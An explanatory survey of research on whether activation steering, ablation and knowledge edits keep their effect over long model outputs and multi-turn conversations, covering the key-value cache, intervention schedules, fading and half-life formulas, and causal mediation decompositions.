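# Whether steering, ablation and editing effects last through long generations and multi-turn conversations

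## Background: how a model writes text and how researchers intervene in it

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. Researchers with access to its internals can alter what it writes without changing the prompt. They can add a vector to the numbers passing through the network (steering), remove a component or a direction from them (ablation), or rewrite some of the network's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question (knowledge editing). These interventions help researchers find out what a part of a model does and offer a way to control tone, refusals and other behaviour.

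The effect of steering is harder to predict after the first few words. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to explain how to calculate a probability. At every token of the answer, they added a vector that represented human body positions. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the steering still on, the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability, with a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics. More than nine in ten of that model's steered answers contained no such restart, and nobody could have told from the opening sentences alone which answers would.

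### From tokens to text

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on verb tense in which Llama-3.1-8B copied the sentence "It is snowing." The model handles this sentence as five tokens: "It", "is", "snow", "ing" and the full stop. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again. After "It" comes "is", then "snow", and so on until the model produces a token that marks the end.

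This loop never deletes a token, so if the model writes something wrong, it can only add more words after the mistake.

Inside the network each token has its own vector, typically of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and each layer adds to it twice. Slightly simplified from Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, the update for the token at position i is:

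h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into next-token probabilities. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 16 remains in the sum at layer 32 unless a later layer cancels it.

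Attention works by comparison. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. The query q of the current token meets the key kⱼ of every token up to and including itself, and the result is a weighted average of the values:

weightⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d), output = Σ (weightⱼ × valueⱼ) / Σ weightⱼ

Here d is the length of the key vectors. To predict "snow" after "It is", the model compares the query at "is" with the keys of "It", "is" and the prompt before them. Each layer runs many of these units, called attention heads, in parallel.

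Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of "It" never change once the model has computed them. The software stores them for reuse in the key-value cache. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) describes this cache as the handle through which the preceding text acts on later computation. Suppose a researcher adds a vector at "It" in layer 16 and stops steering at the next token. The layers above 16 have already computed their keys and values for "It" from the altered stream. These stay in the cache, so every later token can use them even after the steering has stopped.

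### Three kinds of intervention

Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is usually a difference of averages. For a property such as politeness, Zhu and Zhu run 100 sentences that have it and 100 that lack it through the model, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The strength α has to be tuned for each model, since too low a value has no visible effect and too high a value ruins the text. Klerings and colleagues needed values between 5 and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B but between 100 and 250 for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose activations are generally larger. Even a well-chosen strength does not work equally well on every prompt. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 100 concepts and found that the strength at which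 a concept first shows up in the output varies from prompt to prompt, and that similarity between the prompts' activations does not predict this variation.

Ablation takes something away. For a direction r of length one, directional ablation subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along r:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

A two-dimensional example shows how ablation differs from steering. Let r = (1, 0) and h = (3, 1). Steering along r with α = 2 gives (5, 1), and ablation gives (0, 1). If h = (−4, 1) instead, steering gives (−2, 1) and ablation again gives (0, 1). Steering adds 2 to the first coordinate in both cases, while ablation sets it to zero. Zhu and Zhu treat ablation as a special case of steering in which the strength depends on the activation, here α = −(h·r). Researchers can also ablate a whole component of the model, for instance by setting the output of one attention head or one layer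 to zero, which removes its term from the sum.

Many recent experiments take their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild an approximation of the activation. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) writes these two steps as z = σ(xE) and x′ = zD. Each feature has its own direction in the decoder. A researcher can steer by adding that direction to the stream, or ablate by subtracting the feature's current contribution. "Body positions" in the opening case was the label of one such feature. Software generates most of these labels, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that many are unreliable.

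A knowledge edit changes the weights that produce the activations, rather than changing the activations directly. A researcher might alter a weight matrix in one of the MLPs so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", while trying to leave its other answers unchanged. From then on, the model applies the changed matrix to every token, in both the prompt and the answer.

Experiments with a related technique give that last point some support. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and then let the original model generate from the cache that the fine-tuned one had built. The original model picked up habits such as answering in German, but mostly not skills such as extracting records into a fixed format. So changed weights can act while the model processes the prompt or while it writes the answer. LoRA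 fine-tuning alters far more than a single fact, though, so the balance between these two effects may be different for edited facts.

### When the intervention acts

Two experiments can use the same vector at the same strength and still differ in their schedule, meaning the set of tokens at which the intervention is active. Zhu and Zhu write the schedule for a short opening span as a rule for the strength c at position t, counting the last prompt token as t = 0:

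c(t) = c₀ for 0 ≤ t < k, and c(t) = 0 for t ≥ k

With k = 1 the researcher touches a single token. If k covers the whole answer, she steers at every step. The schedule determines what can still be acting on a token far into the answer:

| Schedule | Where the intervention acts | What can still influence token 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Often the last prompt token | One altered cache position; the text written since |
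| Short opening span | The first few positions | A few altered cache positions; the text written since |
| Every generated token | Each step until the answer ends | A fresh push at token 500; altered cache entries; the text |
| Always present | The weights | The changed weights; a cache built with them; the text |

Other schedules fall in between. Gao and colleagues mostly steer all the prompt tokens. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, starting after about the first 256 tokens, to cut needless double-checking from a model's reasoning.

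The effect of a steering vector can depend heavily on where it is applied. Klerings and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat "It is snowing." and steered it towards the past tense at different positions. Steering at the generated "It", just before the verb, produced "It was snowing." Steering at the generated "is" changed nothing, presumably because the output was already in the present tense by then. Steering only the last prompt token also changed nothing. Steering at every step of generation changed more than the tense, and the output began "It was a day". The researchers inspected only a handful of outputs by hand, so these results are little guide to how often each outcome occurs. They do show that a description of a steering vector's effect needs to specify where and for how long the vector was applied.

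### Why the next few tokens cannot show what happens later

Klerings and colleagues remark that earlier interpretability work often tested interventions on a single next token. The arithmetic of generation shows what such a test leaves out. For a prompt x, the probability of an answer y₁, y₂, …, y_T is a product:

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A next-token test measures the first factor. Every later factor is also conditioned on the model's own earlier output, which the intervention has influenced. Once steering has changed "is" to "was", the model is continuing a different sentence. The next tokens here are "snow" and "ing" in either tense, so the rest of the example doesn't show whether the past tense persists. The following sentence might stay in the past tense or return to the present.

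A short test can overstate a steering effect or miss it entirely. In the probability example, it would have shown complete success, because the opening was all about body positions. Zhu and Zhu steered a model at the start of its answer to a mathematics problem towards a particular way of writing the final result, then stopped. The steering still influenced the format of the last line, after all the reasoning in between. Someone who checked only the first twenty tokens could easily have concluded that the steering had no effect.

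Longer outputs also make it hard to tell the text's influence from the cache's. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments cannot separate the two. One tool for separating them is prefill, in which the researcher places given text at the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue from it. (Engineers also use "prefill" to mean a model's first pass over its prompt.) McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and prefilled them into an unsteered model, so that only the words carried over. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, applied the idea to whole conversations. They compared a model's later choice under the cache left over from steering with its choice after it had reprocessed the same words unsteered. Both the words and the leftover cache shifted the choice, so an effect that outlasts the steering could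 come from either or both.

Researchers also have to score the long answers, and there are usually too many to read, so they commonly use a judge model, a second language model instructed to grade the text. In the opening case the judge was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which split each answer into attempts and marked each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it addressed the question. It counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over, so an answer that drifted back to its subject without comment did not count as a recovery. Four other judge models agreed with it and with one another 90 to 96 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained several attempts. McKenzie and colleagues tried a looser judge to catch recoveries that happened without comment, but a human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to the answers that this judge rated 8 or more for recovery. Some of those answers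 had never gone off topic.

Simpler checks help with some of this. Klerings and colleagues fed each output back through the model without steering and used a trained classifier to identify its tense. They also flagged outputs that lacked a verb or were repetitive. This second check matters because garbled text can also lose the steered property, and a score that didn't account for garbling would count that loss as the model recovering.

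A next-token test cannot show what happens when a researcher steers a model, ablates part of it or edits a fact, and the model then keeps writing for hundreds of tokens or through many turns of conversation. The change may hold, fade or reverse, the model may correct it, or the text may break down.

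## What it means for an effect to last, fade, revert or be corrected

An effect is a difference between two runs. Let S₁(t) be the average score of the text at position t when a researcher intervenes, and S₀(t) the average at the same position when she does not. The effect at t is

E(t) = S₁(t) − S₀(t)

A position can be a token, a sentence, a paragraph or a turn of conversation. The score can be anything the researcher can assign to a stretch of text, such as the number of words about the sea. Medical statisticians use the same definition of an effect. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) defines the average total effect of a treatment as the mean outcome with it minus the mean outcome without it. Each patient can supply only one of those outcomes, but a researcher can run a language model on every prompt both with and without the intervention.

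The run without the intervention has to match the run with it in prompts, decoding settings and position, which is the easy one to forget. In one of Vitenko's tests, on 120 mostly easy mathematics questions, steering at paragraph breaks kept the share of paragraphs that open with a doubt marker such as "Wait" at or below 0.5 per cent throughout the answer. Without steering, that share rose from 16.0 per cent in the first five paragraphs to 46.8 per cent in paragraphs 31 to 50. E(t) therefore went from −16 points to about −47, but as a proportion, steering cut the share by 99 to 100 per cent at every position. The effect grew if measured as a difference and held steady if measured as a ratio, so a researcher should choose the measure before seeing the curve. The late figures also come only from answers with at least 31 paragraphs, and steering tends to shorten answers, so the steered and unsteered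 figures may not cover the same questions.

Without a matched run that omits the intervention, an effect that has faded can appear to persist. *DIAL* (2026) reports a ten-turn conversation in which a model had to keep expressing a concept. With an instruction in the prompt, the model's score had fallen to 0.20 by the tenth turn. With no instruction and no steering, it scored 0.16, so the instruction's remaining effect was 0.04.

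Sampling can produce a different text on each run, but E(t) depends only on averages over runs. A claim about a single text, such as "this answer would have stayed on topic without the steering", also requires knowing what that same run would have produced without the intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats sampling as a fixed calculation that scores each candidate token, plus a random number added to each score. The token with the highest total is chosen. Reusing the same random numbers with and without the intervention gives a pair of texts that differ only because of it. The pairing is partly a matter of convention, since other ways of adding noise can produce the same averages but different pairs.

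### Six outcomes

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards the topic of the sea and asks it how to repot a fern. Without steering, its answers never mention the sea. The sample texts below are invented, and each could be mistaken for an example of a different outcome from the one it illustrates.

**Persistence** means that E(t) stays about the same size at later positions. "About the same" needs a margin, because a small experiment can easily fail to detect a large drop. Vitenko faced a similar problem with accuracy, and fixed a tolerance of two percentage points before testing. A method passed only if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval stayed above a loss of that size. A persistent effect can look like a fading one when the unsteered text changes as well. Let the question be how to spend a day in Brighton:

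> Start on the beach, watch the waves, then walk along the pier. […] Have dinner at a restaurant near the sea.

The steered answer has three seaside words at the start and one at the end. An unsteered answer that opens with the beach and the pier and ends with dinner in town has two at the start and none at the end, so the difference between the two answers is one word at both points.

**Fading** means that the effect shrinks gradually:

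> Like a ship in too small a harbour, your fern wants a bigger berth. […] Pour in the compost as gently as a tide. […] Water it and keep it out of the sun.

If a model steered to write about the sea produces three sea images in its first passage, one in the second and none in the third, the effect may have faded gradually, or the model may have dropped the subject abruptly after the second passage. One short text is not enough to tell which happened, and averaging over many texts makes the two harder to distinguish. If every answer abandons the sea all at once, with a 10 per cent chance of doing so at each sentence, the average effect falls smoothly by 10 per cent a sentence, although no individual answer fades. A researcher who wants to claim gradual fading therefore has to look at individual texts as well as the mean curve.

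**Reversion** means that the model goes back to its original answer or behaviour after first showing the changed one. For an edited fact it might seem to look like this:

> The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The nearest station is Bir-Hakeim, on the Paris Métro.

Suppose an edit changes the city a model gives for a landmark from Paris to another city, and the model later says the nearest station is one in Paris. The model may have reverted, but it is equally possible that the edit changed the city and never changed what the model had stored about the station. To find out, the researcher has to ask for the city again. If the model now answers Paris, it has reverted.

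A model can revert with or without comment. In a **silent return** the text resumes its normal course and contains no remark about the change:

> The fern is a small boat in need of a wider harbour. Choose a pot two inches wider, fill the base with compost and water well.

This could be an ordinary answer with a decorative opening, though someone comparing only the first and last sentences might record it as fading. Classifying it as a silent return therefore requires evidence of a clear effect early on.

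**Explicit self-correction** means that the model writes that it went wrong and starts again. The phrase alone is not enough to connect the correction with the intervention:

> Lower the fern into its harbour and set it on the windowsill. Wait, that's wrong. Ferns dislike direct sun, so moor it on a shelf.

Here the model corrects a gardening mistake but still mentions the sea, so the steering effect persists. A "Wait" is stronger evidence of recovery when the model rarely writes one without steering. McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers, so it is reasonable to attribute the restarts in their steered answers to the steering. The small reasoning model in Vitenko's test opened more than a third of its later paragraphs with a doubt marker even without steering, so a count of these markers would be weak evidence of recovery unless it were compared with a matched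 unsteered run.

**Breakdown** means that the text becomes repetitive or incoherent:

> Put the fern in the pot and the pot in the pot and the pot in the pot and the pot

The text no longer mentions the sea, so a score that only measured mentions of the sea would show a return to normal. If the model had got stuck repeating "the sea and the sea and the sea", the same score would show a very strong, persistent effect. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a case like the second, from 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five concepts. With the paper's own steering method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95 to 98 per cent over the conversation. A researcher who scored only the concept would have reported that the effect had lasted and perhaps grown slightly stronger. But the share of replies that expressed the concept and were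 also fluent fell from 93 to 80 per cent, so the share that expressed it without being fluent rose from about 2 to 18 per cent.

### A formula for fading

The simplest model of fading assumes that the effect loses the same fraction of its size at every step:

E(t) = E₀ · ρᵗ, with 0 < ρ < 1

E₀ is the effect at the start and ρ is the fraction that survives each step. The half-life, the number of steps after which half the effect remains, follows from setting ρᵗ to 0.5:

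half-life = ln 0.5 / ln ρ

With E₀ = 40 points and ρ = 0.9 per turn, the half-life is about 6.6 turns. The effect is 13.9 points after ten turns and 4.9 after twenty. With ρ = 0.99 the half-life is 69 turns. If the formula fits the data, a plot of ln E(t) against t should be a straight line with slope ln ρ.

Often it will not. Some effects fall towards a floor above zero, and then a better model is

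E(t) = F + (E₀ − F) · ρᵗ

An effect that measures 40, 28, 22, 19 and 17.5 on successive turns exactly fits a floor of 16 with ρ = 0.5. Someone who had only the first two measurements and assumed no floor would estimate ρ = 0.7 and predict an effect of about 1 point after ten turns, when the true value would be 16.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found something like a floor in a neighbouring problem. They studied how models drift from a user's goal over a conversation, with no change to the activations, and measured how far each model's token probabilities lay from those of GPT-4.1. This distance D levelled off instead of growing without limit. To estimate the level, they regressed the change from one turn to the next on the current distance:

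D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t)

The distance stops changing, on average, at D* = −a/b. When b lies between −1 and 0, the gap between D and D* shrinks by a factor of 1 + b each turn, which is the floor formula with ρ = 1 + b. The estimated D* for Llama-3.1-8B was 20.4, or 17.6 when the conversation included reminders of the goal. A negative b is fairly weak evidence that the distance really tends to return to a particular level, because measurement noise also makes b negative. A lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one.

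The same statistical trap can make effects appear to fade when they haven't. If a researcher tests many effects and follows up only those that looked large at first, some will have looked large by chance and will shrink on the next measurement. To avoid this, *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of whether models respond differently after a user has confided in them, selects effects using one half of the conversations and estimates their decline using the other half. The effects still declined over four later turns, but 30 of the 38 that were detectable at the start were still detectable at the end. Over so few turns, it is hard to tell whether effects shrink by a constant amount or a constant fraction each turn. The difference matters in longer conversations, because an effect that shrinks by a constant amount soon reaches zero.

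When answers restart suddenly, so that the effect runs 40, 40, 40, 0, 0, the share of answers that still show the effect at each position is more useful than a half-life. Medical trials report survival in the same way. Loops also distort the fit, because the score stays at whatever value the repeated phrase has. Researchers should report how many texts loop and where the loops start, because dropping those texts leaves only the least degraded answers at later positions.

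### While the intervention is on, and after it stops

A steering effect can last in two senses. It can still be present at token 500 while steering is applied, or it can remain at token 500 as an after-effect of steering that stopped at token 20. An effect that stays at 40 points during steering but drops to zero a few tokens after steering stops lasts only in the first sense. For the after-effect, t in the fading formula should count from the moment steering stops.

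The timing of an intervention usually determines whether an experiment can show its effect while it continues or what remains after it stops. Vitenko's results on doubt markers concern steering that continues to the end of the reasoning, while Zhu and Zhu's results on answer formats concern what remains after a short burst at the start. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that alters the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, so any effect on later tokens is an after-effect. Knowledge edits have no natural end, so a researcher who wants to measure what remains after one has to restore the original weights partway through the text.

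### Splitting the effect into three parts

Suppose a researcher has been steering a model for 500 tokens. The steering she is still applying, the cache entries it has altered and the text so far can all make the next words more likely to be about the sea. She can estimate the effect of each by switching them off in turn. The scores in this table are invented.

| Run | Steering now | Cache | Text so far | Score |
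|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full intervention | On | Steered | Steered | 60 |
| Steering stopped | Off | Steered | Steered | 45 |
| Cache recomputed | Off | Unsteered | Steered | 40 |
| No intervention | Off | Unsteered | Unsteered | 10 |

The total effect is 60 − 10 = 50 points. Stopping the steering lowers the score by 15, to 45, and this is the part due to the intervention acting now. For the third run she feeds the same words through the unsteered model, which builds a fresh cache from them. The score drops by another 5, to 40, and this is the part due to the old cache. The remaining 30 points, 60 per cent of the effect in this example, are due to the words and disappear only when the text changes. The drop from 45 to 40 comes from the same comparison of caches that Berg and Kaiser made for a single later choice.

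The score should cover only a short stretch of new text. After a few sentences, the run with steering on and the run with steering stopped no longer share the same text, and some of the 15 points come from words just written under steering. Replay avoids this problem by running a fixed text through the model under each condition and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. However, replay measures how likely the model rates the words it is given, which may differ from what it would write. The procedure is the same for an edited fact, with the edited weights in place of the vector.

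The three parts also depend on the order of switching. Add a fifth invented run, in which the researcher turns steering on only now, with a text and cache that have never been near the vector, and let it score 35. Here the vector adds 25 points, where on top of the steered text it added 15. Perhaps a passage already full of waves leaves it less to do. Treating cache and text together as the history, there are now two correct ways to divide the 50 points:

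- Steering now 15, history 35 (stop the steering first)
- Steering now 25, history 25 (remove the history first)

Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, work out this problem for effects that pass through intermediate variables, or mediators. Their example is heavy drinking, which may raise blood pressure through body weight, through liver function, or directly. With one mediator, there are two valid ways to split the total effect, depending on which part includes the interaction. With two mediators, where the first can affect the second, there are four paths and 24 valid splits. A researcher who changes current steering, cache and text one at a time can do so in six orders.

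One remedy is to keep the interaction as a separate term, as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* does in its formulas. In the example, steering alone gives 25, history alone gives 35, and the interaction is −10, for a total of 50. Daniel and colleagues suggest averaging over the valid splits and reporting how much they vary. Here the averages would be 20 for current steering and 30 for the history.

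Language models are much better suited to this kind of analysis than patients are. Nobody can observe a heavy drinker's blood pressure at the body weight he would have had if he had never drunk, so Nguyen and colleagues stress that such splits rest on assumptions nobody can test. With a language model, though, a researcher can pair a steered cache with unsteered words by steering the model while it reads them. She can therefore run all the combinations and see how much the order matters. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), for example, swaps cached states in both directions between edited and unedited runs.

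### Two hard cases

A model may apologise and then carry on as before:

> Sorry, I keep going on about the sea. Let me start again. Lower the fern into its new harbour and let the compost rise like a tide.

An answer that announces a correction but stays mostly on the wrong subject contains explicit self-correction, even though the effect, measured by E(t), persists. Researchers should record the correction and the persistence separately. McKenzie and colleagues found restarts in 7.4 per cent of the steered answers from Llama-3.3-70B, but restarts that led to a better final attempt in only 3.8 per cent. Any rise in the judge's score counted as better, so an attempt that went from 10 to 15 out of 100 would qualify even if it was still mostly about the wrong subject. The share of answers that announced a correction and fully returned to the question therefore can't be higher than 3.8 per cent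 and may well be lower.

In the other case, the model has already written the edited fact down. With the Eiffel Tower edit in place, it writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" early in a long answer, and forty sentences later it advises a traveller who wants to see the tower to fly to Rome. Compared with the unedited model, the effect has persisted. To test whether the edit still contributes, the researcher restores the original weights, rebuilds the cache from the same text, and asks for the flight advice again. If the answer is still Rome, the written sentence is enough to sustain the effect.

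To find out whether the sentence is the only thing sustaining the effect, she also has to keep the edited weights and replace the early sentence with something neutral, such as "The Eiffel Tower is a famous landmark." If the model now recommends Paris, it had kept the edited fact only because it had written it down. If it still recommends Rome, the weights and the sentence are each sufficient alone, and whichever she removes second will be credited with the whole effect. She should then report both results, because a single split between the two would mislead.

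## How an effect is carried forward after the intervention stops

Once a researcher stops steering, the effect can continue only through the altered key-value cache and the text the model has already written. Experiments on brief interventions give some idea of how much each contributes.

### Steering one token and then stopping

Zhu and Zhu give the broadest evidence that a brief intervention can affect a model's output much later. In their method, Prefix Steering, the researcher adds a vector at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the first four tokens of the answer, and then stops intervening. They compared both versions with steering at every token, with a written instruction and with no intervention. They tested two sizes of Qwen3 and two of OLMo 3, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the five tasks concerned content and tone: refusing harmful requests,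 sounding positive and being polite. In the other two, the model solved a mathematics problem and had to end with a line in a set format, with the result either in a LaTeX box or in plain text.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and it generally reduced accuracy on benchmark questions less. Steering every token still gave stronger control in some cases. Steering only a few tokens did not always mean steering them weakly, though. Zhu and Zhu tested strengths from a hundredth of the typical length of an activation to ten times that length, and kept whichever gave the most control while preserving at least 80 per cent of the model's normal benchmark score.

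One of their examples is a request for instructions for making a synthetic opioid. They steered only the last prompt token, and the model began its answer with "Sorry" and then refused. The text alone could explain the refusal, since an answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal whatever the cache contains. The scoring doesn't show whether the effect lasted either, because a judge model gave each answer a single label, and answers on these three tasks stopped at 512 tokens. An effect that shrank by half over those tokens could have received the same label as one that held steady.

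The mathematics tasks are more informative because the effect had to last through the reasoning. The steering stopped at or near the start of an answer that could run to 4,096 tokens, and the judge accepted only a separate last line in the exact form required, ignoring any earlier use of the same phrase. The vector was again a difference of averages, this time between the same problems with and without the format instruction, so it approximates how a real instruction changes the activations at the last prompt token.

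A written instruction worked well for the boxed format, but steering gave stronger control for the plain one. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers, so getting plain text means overriding that tendency. If that is right, the plain-text task is the better test of persistence, because a model would tend to go back to boxes if the effect wore off.

Zhu and Zhu leave two explanations open. Steering may alter a lasting internal state, something like a belief, that continues to control what the model writes. Or it may change the first words, which then serve as context for the rest.

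### How one altered token can stand in for an instruction

For the first explanation to hold, one altered position must be able to give later tokens roughly what a written instruction would. Zhu and Zhu prove that this is possible for a single attention head, but their result depends heavily on its assumptions.

Suppose a head gives the last prompt token a weight of 2 and that token's value is 1. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers will do here.) Now append an instruction token with weight 3 and value 6. Together the two tokens have a weight of 5 and contribute 2 × 1 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the weighted sum. If the researcher leaves out the instruction and instead steers the last prompt token until it has weight 5 and value 4, it also contributes 5 × 4 = 20. The head's output is then the same in both cases. In symbols, the steered token n has to take over the role of itself and the instruction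 token p:

a′ = aₙ + aₚ

v′ = (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

Here a is the attention weight before the head divides by the total. One vector has to set both this weight and the token's value. This is possible if some direction changes how well the token's key matches the query without changing the token's value. The researcher can choose the part of the vector that gives the right value, then move along that direction until the weight is also right.

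The match is built for one query, and every later token has a different one. It still holds exactly if the query changes only at right angles to two particular directions. In a head whose queries have 128 numbers, the query can therefore vary freely in at least 126 dimensions. For other changes, the error is at most proportional to the distance from the nearest query for which the match is exact. So one altered token could, in principle, act on many later tokens much as an instruction would. The guarantee weakens as the instruction gets longer or the researcher steers more tokens, because each can add directions in which the query must not change. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow with the number of tokens.

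The proof compares the two cases at one layer and assumes that the other tokens' activations stay constant. During real generation, both the steering and the instruction change later activations, and soon the words too. A single vector may also not work for all the heads in a layer at once. And the behavioural experiments used ordinary averages as vectors, which pointed only partly in the same direction as the vectors from the proof. The proof therefore makes a lasting influence through the cache plausible, but it doesn't show that this influence is why the mathematics answers kept their format.

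### One strong push in place of many weak ones

A related result says how strong a single push must be to replace steering at many positions. If the researcher would otherwise add a vector with strength λ at every position in a set S, the strength she needs at one position j is

β* = λ · (Σ aᵢ over all i in S) / aⱼ

Suppose a researcher steers four positions with λ = 2, and a later token attends to them with weights of 4, 1, 2 and 3. To get the same result by steering only the first position, she needs β* = 2 × (4 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 5. The replacement is exact if the vector changes the values but not the attention weights. The more the vector changes the match between keys and queries, the larger the error can be.

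Zhu and Zhu tested the rule on OLMo 3 7B by comparing steering at 128 positions, at strength 0.1, with steering at a single position. Over 100 prompts, the strength given by the rule, β*, produced the smallest average mismatch of the strengths they tried. They did not use the rule to choose strengths for the behavioural experiments, because imitating continuous steering perfectly might also reproduce its damage to accuracy.

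The rule also suggests how an effect carried by the cache might fade. The weights depend on the query, so each later token has its own β*. Suppose a later token gives the first position a weight of 1 instead of 4, and the other three weights stay the same. Continuous steering would then contribute 2 × 7 = 14, while the single push of 5 would contribute 5 × 1 = 5, about a third as much. The push contributes less because the model attends less to the stored entry, which is itself unchanged. If some head kept attending strongly to the last prompt token, the push could be as effective after a thousand tokens as after ten.

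### Changing the cache directly

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* describes a method that skips the activations and alters the stored entries themselves. The vectors come from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the other contains the same kind of examples with only the final answers. The researcher records the keys and values at the last prompt token, averages the differences over many pairs, and obtains one key vector and one value vector for each layer. When a new question arrives, the model first processes the prompt as usual. The researcher then changes one position in the cache:

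K* = K + cₖSₖ

V* = V + cᵥSᵥ

Sₖ and Sᵥ are the two vectors, and cₖ and cᵥ are their strengths. After this single change, generation proceeds normally, and every later token can attend to the altered position.

If a later token gives the position 2 per cent of a head's attention, 2 per cent of the added value reaches the head's output. The added key changes that percentage because it multiplies the position's unnormalised attention weight by exp(cₖ q·Sₖ / √d), where q is the later token's query. When the exponent is 0.7, this weight doubles and the percentage rises to about 4. When the query is at right angles to Sₖ, the added key leaves the percentage unchanged.

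Cache steering differs from steering the last prompt token in how it can affect the first word of the answer. The model predicts that word from the activation at the last prompt token, so Prefix Steering can change it directly, which may be how "Sorry" came about. With cache steering, the researcher appends a neutral token, such as a line break, and the model predicts the first word from there. The altered cache entry can affect that word only through attention. Any effect of cache steering on the opening of an answer is therefore evidence that the model can use an altered cache, at least briefly.

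Cache steering was tested on six small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and four reasoning benchmarks. With greedy decoding, accuracy was higher with steering than without it in 20 of the 24 combinations. Llama-3.2-3B gained most on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, going from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent. Many of the other gains were around a percentage point or less. With sampling, accuracy was higher in only 14 of the 24 combinations, and for only one of the six models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

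Even a large gain would not show what sustains the reasoning. If the altered cache leads the model to write a first step, that step makes a second more likely, and the altered cache may no longer be needed. *KV Cache Steering* also argues that a one-time change avoids the build-up that comes from steering every token, since the stored entry never passes through the layers again. That is true of the altered entry itself, but each new token that attends to it stores keys and values that partly depend on it, so the change can still spread.

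### What remains when the text is fixed

Replay removes the contribution of the words. Vitenko replayed 789 answers to difficult questions, 1.93 million tokens in all, from a small Qwen3 model that had been steered against doubt at every paragraph break, and compared the probability of every token with and without the steering.

About 1 per cent of the tokens came directly after a steered break. Steering changed their probabilities by a median ratio of 793 between the two runs. For all the other tokens, the two runs differed only in the altered cache. Their median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. Only 30 of the 1.9 million ratios exceeded 10.

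This is good evidence that the edits were not piling up and disrupting the model, which was Vitenko's concern, but weaker evidence that a cache cannot carry a specific behaviour. Many tokens in a mathematical argument are almost certain given the previous ones, which leaves little for the cache to change. For example, if the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.99 in one run and 0.98 in the other, the ratio is close to 1.

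The remaining 0.9 per cent is roughly 17,000 tokens, or about 22 in an average answer of 2,450 tokens. The choice between a boxed and a plain result may depend on only a handful of tokens, so a cache effect could decide the format of the last line of every answer and still fall within that 0.9 per cent.

This vector was also unlikely to have a long-range influence. It determined how the next paragraph opened, and it did so at the next token. Vitenko added it about 70 per cent of the way through the network, so only the layers above that point stored altered keys and values. A vector that represents an output format, added at a lower layer, would alter the keys and values in more layers and might affect much later tokens.

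In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) examined the model's internal state one token after a single steering intervention. The vectors steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a particular type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. Morise ran the model over a prepared text, added the vector at layer 16 at one chosen token, and used sparse autoencoders to record which features were active at several layers. Morise then measured how far the pattern of active features was from the typical pattern for the target questions. The experiment covered 200 texts, with four positions tested in each.

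At the steered token, the distance changed smoothly with the strength of the vector in layer 16 and in every later layer that Morise measured. One token later, the curve at layer 16 looked almost the same, but this doesn't show strong persistence, because the four-token measurement window still included the steered token. Morise concludes that the carry-over "appears to be small".

In a second condition, Morise let the model choose the token at the steered step and fed that token back in place of the prepared one. The curves for the next step were very similar in both conditions, so replacing that token had little effect on the measured state. Morise infers that a researcher who wants a continuous effect should steer repeatedly.

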